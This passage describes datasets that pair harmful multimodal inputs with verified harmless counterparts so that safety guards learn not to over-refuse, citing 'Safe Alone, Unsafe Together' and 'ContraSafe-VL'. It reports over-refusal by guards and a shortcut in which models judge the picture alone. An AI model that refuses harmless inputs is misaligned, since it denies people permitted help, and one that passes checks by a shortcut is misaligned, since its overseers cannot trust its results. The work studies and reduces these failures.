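Other developers have put harmless counterparts into the training data. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) describes a guard for groups of images that are harmful only in combination. Its dataset matches 1,434 harmful groups with the same number of groups that people verified as safe, so that the guard doesn't learn to flag every combination.

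*ContraSafe-VL* (2026) applies the idea to image and text. Its 53,101 training examples include 10,115 pairs in which the same question comes with two different pictures, one making it harmful and the other harmless. Models trained on the data reportedly balanced safety and over-refusal better. A model can't get both cases right by reading the question alone, but it might by judging the picture alone, which is the shortcut that Zhang and colleagues found in existing benchmarks.
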